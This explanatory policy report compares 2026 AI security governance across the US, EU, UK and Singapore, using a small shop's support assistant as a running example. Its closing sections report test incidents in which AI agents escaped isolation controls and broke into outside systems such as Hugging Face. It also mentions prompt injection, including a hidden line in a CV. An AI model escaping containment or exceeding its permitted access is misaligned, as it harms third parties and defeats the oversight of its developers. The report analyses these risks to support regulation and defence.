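President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), part of it tells agencies to strengthen the government's own systems. Another part asks them to design a voluntary framework for AI developers, which would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". Agencies test the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides.
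2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the trusted partners get access, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order calls the framework voluntary and rules out using this part of it to create a mandatory licence, although the National Law Review article calls early access a "requirement".

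Developers may still feel pressure to take part after seeing the administration restrict a competitor's model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It lists the suspension among the administration's "other approaches", so the order was not necessarily the legal basis for it. In *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, Tews (2026) asks whether a voluntary framework could become coercive in practice.

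The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order left agencies to set the threshold for a covered model and provided no new money. Storing details of powerful models in federal systems also gives attackers another target.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the framework works. According to Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. The column's writer argues that there is little to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is immature, and that secrecy could protect knowledge useful for cyber operations. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but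 the government could still publish which models it tested. Without that information, a customer cannot know whether a new model passed, was exempt or never went through the process.

The order requires nothing of the shop, though the shop may benefit indirectly. It sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This priority more clearly covers a criminal who uses a model to attack the shop's server than a customer who types a hostile email himself.

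### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's guidance is more relevant to deployers. Its Cybersecurity Framework lists results that any organisation should aim for, such as controlling who can log in. NIST calls a version adapted to a group's shared needs a "community profile", and it already has profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of a profile for AI, published on 16 December 2025. It has three focus areas.

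| Focus area | Purpose | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protect the AI systems that an organisation uses | Limit what the support assistant can read |
| Defend | Use AI to improve cyber defence | Flag unusual logins to the order database |
| Thwart | Resist attackers who use AI | Prepare employees for convincing fake emails from "the bank" |

The assistant belongs under Secure. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft gives customer service as an example under that heading.

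One outcome in the framework is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides, gives different advice on this for each of the three areas. Under Secure, an AI system may need its own identity so that the organisation can trace its actions. Under Defend, AI can detect credential misuse that older rules would miss. Under Thwart, standard practices apply, but they matter more because AI makes credentials easier to steal. The Secure advice is similar to CoSAI's advice on agent identity.

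The slides also list MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange among the references for this entry, which is another way industry guidance can gain influence. If a law or contract later named the Profile, companies would probably use those references to interpret it, even though they are only examples.

NIST has not settled how the Profile should set priorities. The draft gives each piece of advice one of three priority levels, and people who commented found the definitions and method unclear. NIST discussed four options:

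- Keep the three levels and define them better.
- Add a fourth level for work that organisations should do before anything else.
- Replace the levels with a measure of how far AI security differs from ordinary security.
- Remove priorities altogether.

Replacing the priority levels could mislead readers. In the slides' example, managing identities under Secure has priority 1 on the present scale but is rated "minimal" on the new one. An organisation could conclude that this work can wait, although "minimal" means only that ordinary security practice already covers most of it.

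The comment period ended on 30 January 2026. Participants at a workshop that month raised the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms and worked examples, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but in November its project web page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft. The shop can use the preliminary version for ideas, but a contract that requires "compliance with the Cyber AI Profile" would refer to a document that may still change considerably.

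### The SP 800-53 overlays

SP 800-53 is the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. NIST expects AI to need largely the same controls as other software, so an agency would add to its existing work.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases. The table matches them by title to the volumes in the April slides.

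| Use case | Planned volume | Where it would matter to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI, such as an LLM assistant | 8605B | Answering customers' emails |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | 8605A | A model that estimates the risk of fraud |
| A single agent | 8605D | The refund tool |
| Several agents working together | 8605D | An assistant that consults a fraud-checking agent |
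| Security controls for AI developers | 8605C | The company that supplies the model |

To write each overlay, NIST defines the use case, assesses its cybersecurity risks, selects and adapts controls to manage them, and looks for risks that the existing controls do not cover. The method assumes that the organisation already has a security programme, a stated tolerance for risk and some experience with SP 800-53. A federal agency or large bank will meet these conditions. The kettle shop probably won't, but it could still ask its suppliers which of the controls they use.

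The work is at an early stage. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026. In early December 2026, the project's page listed no later draft. The outline covers predictive AI, so it offers little guidance on assistants that answer emails or pay refunds. The April slides scheduled the whole series for 2026 to early 2027. To meet that schedule, NIST would now have to publish several volumes within a few months.

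On 20 October 2026, NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the official term also covers simple tools such as fraud scores. NIST did not alter earlier documents, so finding the guidance may require searching for both names.

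On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them, focusing on agents. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards a common language and, like the October incident practices, is voluntary.

If NIST finishes the overlays, their most likely route to legal force is government purchasing. An agency could require a supplier's AI product to meet the relevant overlay, and assessors could check it using NIST's existing procedures for SP 800-53 controls. A supplier that met the requirement for one agency could offer the same product and evidence to private customers.

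### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is law, and its duties depend on the use and the model. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where relevant, measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act lists systems that screen job applicants as high-risk, but not an assistant that answers questions about kettles. If the CV-scoring system in David C's example were sold in the EU, its provider would therefore have to deal with the line hidden in a candidate's CV.

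These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover.

"Appropriate" cybersecurity is hard to test, so companies need a technical standard to make it specific. Under Article 40, a system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption starts only when the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI standards, and the delay was one reason for the new dates. Providers can use the draft cybersecurity standard to prepare, but following a draft doesn't give them the presumption.

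Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most powerful models offered for many uses. Their developers must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

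A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts. But the Commission has indicated that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

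METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) mainly on the code's chapter on safety and security. The framework is a sample policy for an imaginary developer. METR put it in the public domain, so any company can copy it, but copying the policy does not show that a company carries it out.

The Act's most useful effect for the shop is indirect, since it may require the developer of the shop's model to test the model against adversaries and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act does not entitle the shop to see every result, so the shop still needs the contract terms on testing and incident notices.

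### The United Kingdom and Singapore

In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and the American agency CISA published joint guidelines endorsed by 16 other nations, according to SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from new global AI security guidelines*. The guidelines advise companies that supply AI components to take responsibility for security further down the supply chain, because customers often cannot see or judge the risks. This places more responsibility on suppliers than CoSAI's shared responsibility framework does.

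The UK government built on these guidelines in its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. The code has 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement. It assigns duties to developers, to organisations that control data, and to "system operators", which include deployers such as the shop. Operators are supposed to test a system, with the developer's support, before they deploy it.

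ETSI based its technical specification TS 104 223 on the UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Its numbered provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a buyer can easily copy them into a contract. TS 104 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, because the Commission gave the task of writing those standards to CEN and CENELEC. Following it therefore does not create a presumption that a product meets EU law.

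Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024. They cover each stage of a system's life and recommend that its owner begin with a risk assessment. A companion guide suggests practical measures for each stage. The shop could choose the measures that address its own threats, much as it does with OWASP's lists.

Singapore's government puts more effort into helping companies test. IMDA's pilot and starter kit, and the Litmus service for government agencies, give companies and officials methods they can use immediately. Private companies take part by choice, but if an agency refuses to launch a chatbot that scores below Litmus's default pass mark, the test becomes compulsory for the chatbot's developer.

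The table compares the main instruments.

| Place | Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Who is covered | Testing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities | Classified government tests, if the developer takes part | None |
| United States | NIST's Profile and overlays | Voluntary for private companies; unfinished | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | No fixed test | None |
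| European Union | AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers, with some duties for deployers | Required before sale or use | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| European Union | AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Required, including adversarial tests | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
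| United Kingdom | Code of practice and TS 104 223 | Voluntary | Developers, operators and organisations that control data | Expected before deployment | None |
| Singapore | Guidelines and testing programme | Voluntary | Owners of AI systems | Recommended | None |

The last column covers only these instruments. Data protection law in the EU, the UK and Singapore also requires companies to protect personal data, and regulators can fine them for serious failures whether or not an AI system was involved. Binding rules in all three places therefore already cover the shop's largest risk, the theft of customers' order data. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so the shop's duties there depend more on state law.

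### Flexible guidance or enforceable duties

American politicians began to question the voluntary approach after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. House Democrats have signalled plans to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws, as Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. However, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, jointly called for strong security standards for autonomous agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

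One argument for flexible guidance is that the field changes quickly, so a law that required a particular defence could soon be obsolete. NIST's overlays were still unfinished more than 15 months after the concept paper, and legislators would probably take even longer to revise a detailed rule. Another argument is that some requirements would be impossible to meet. If David C is right that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, every deployer would violate a legal duty to prevent all prompt injection.

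In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, argues that the test incidents involved much older problems, and that some of the world's largest technology companies failed to take basic precautions when testing models on internet-connected systems. The resulting breaches affected Hugging Face and an Australian healthcare website, among others. Because monitoring was poor, developers did not discover most of the incidents until long afterwards.

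In the EFF's *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) want new legislation to concentrate on risks that the incidents demonstrated, rather than every imaginable danger, and to close gaps in existing law so that companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security. They say stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face attack or made it less serious. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) likewise blames faulty test environments, which established standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents.

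OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* puts more emphasis on the models' abilities. It describes agents that got around controls meant to isolate them, although it acknowledges that the company had reduced their safeguards for the test. These accounts support different remedies. If ordinary isolation would have held, lawmakers mainly need to make companies use it. If capable agents can escape from well-built test environments, companies also need methods that no existing standard contains. Investigators could help settle this by rebuilding the test environment with the recommended isolation and seeing whether the same agents still escape.

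OpenAI wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers such as the shop, and users to secure the systems they control. The proposal is reasonable in principle, because only the shop can fix its own search filter, but it would spread legal responsibility from a few rich developers to millions of small companies. Lawmakers would need to match each duty to what a company can control.

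A rule can also be weaker than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal for mandatory government evaluations before release. Under this proposal, evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if they missed a deadline. The rule's effect would therefore depend on whether the agency had enough staff and tools to meet its deadlines. The institute suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also sees liability for severe harm as an important backstop.

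Liability matters because a company does not bear all the harm it causes. In the shop's threat model, data theft costs an average of $20,000 a year. Suppose customers bear 80% of that, so the shop's own expected loss is $4,000. Controls that remove the risk for $5,000 a year would benefit the shop and its customers taken together, but the shop itself would lose $1,000 a year by adopting them. If it had to compensate its customers in full, it would instead save $15,000 a year.

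Enforcement costs money. If the shop also had to pay $30,000 a year for lawyers and certificates, the total cost would exceed the expected loss. This argues strongly against requiring a kettle shop to complete a frontier developer's paperwork, but only weakly against a few duties that an inspector can check cheaply, such as limiting each customer's search to their own orders or reporting a serious leak.

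Reporting duties are the easiest to justify at present because they don't require lawmakers to choose a defence, and they would produce the incident records that OWASP and others need to find out which defences work. Without a clear threshold, though, companies might report every odd answer, making the serious cases hard to find.

### National concerns that deployment guidance does not reach

A deployer that limits its own assistant still cannot control what criminals or foreign governments do with the same model. An attacker could use a powerful model to help break into the shop's website without emailing the assistant. The article on the senators' letter reports that AI has found flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that government sites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after researchers disclosed critical PHP flaws. Refund caps and prompt-injection tests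 would not protect the shop from such an attack. The shop needs quick software updates, and PHP's maintainers need time and money to write them.

Governments also worry that someone will steal the parameters of a leading model, since a thief could then run it without the developer's filters or account checks. If the shop rents its model, it doesn't hold these files. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy recommendations named after a powerful Anthropic model, proposes that the NSA work with developers and data centres to detect threats. It also proposes a small trial of more secure ways to run models, to find out whether they are practical and what they cost.

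IAPS estimates that China's AI industry is about seven to eight months behind the American frontier and recommends more intelligence work to track the gap. If the estimate is right, keeping a dangerous capability out of one country's products gives defenders only months. They can use that time to repair vulnerable software, which is the purpose of the clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409.

Deployment guidance also applies too late to prevent some accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a developer's test, so no customer could have stopped them with a contract or a filter. Only the developer, or a government with the power to inspect it, could have checked the test's isolation beforehand.
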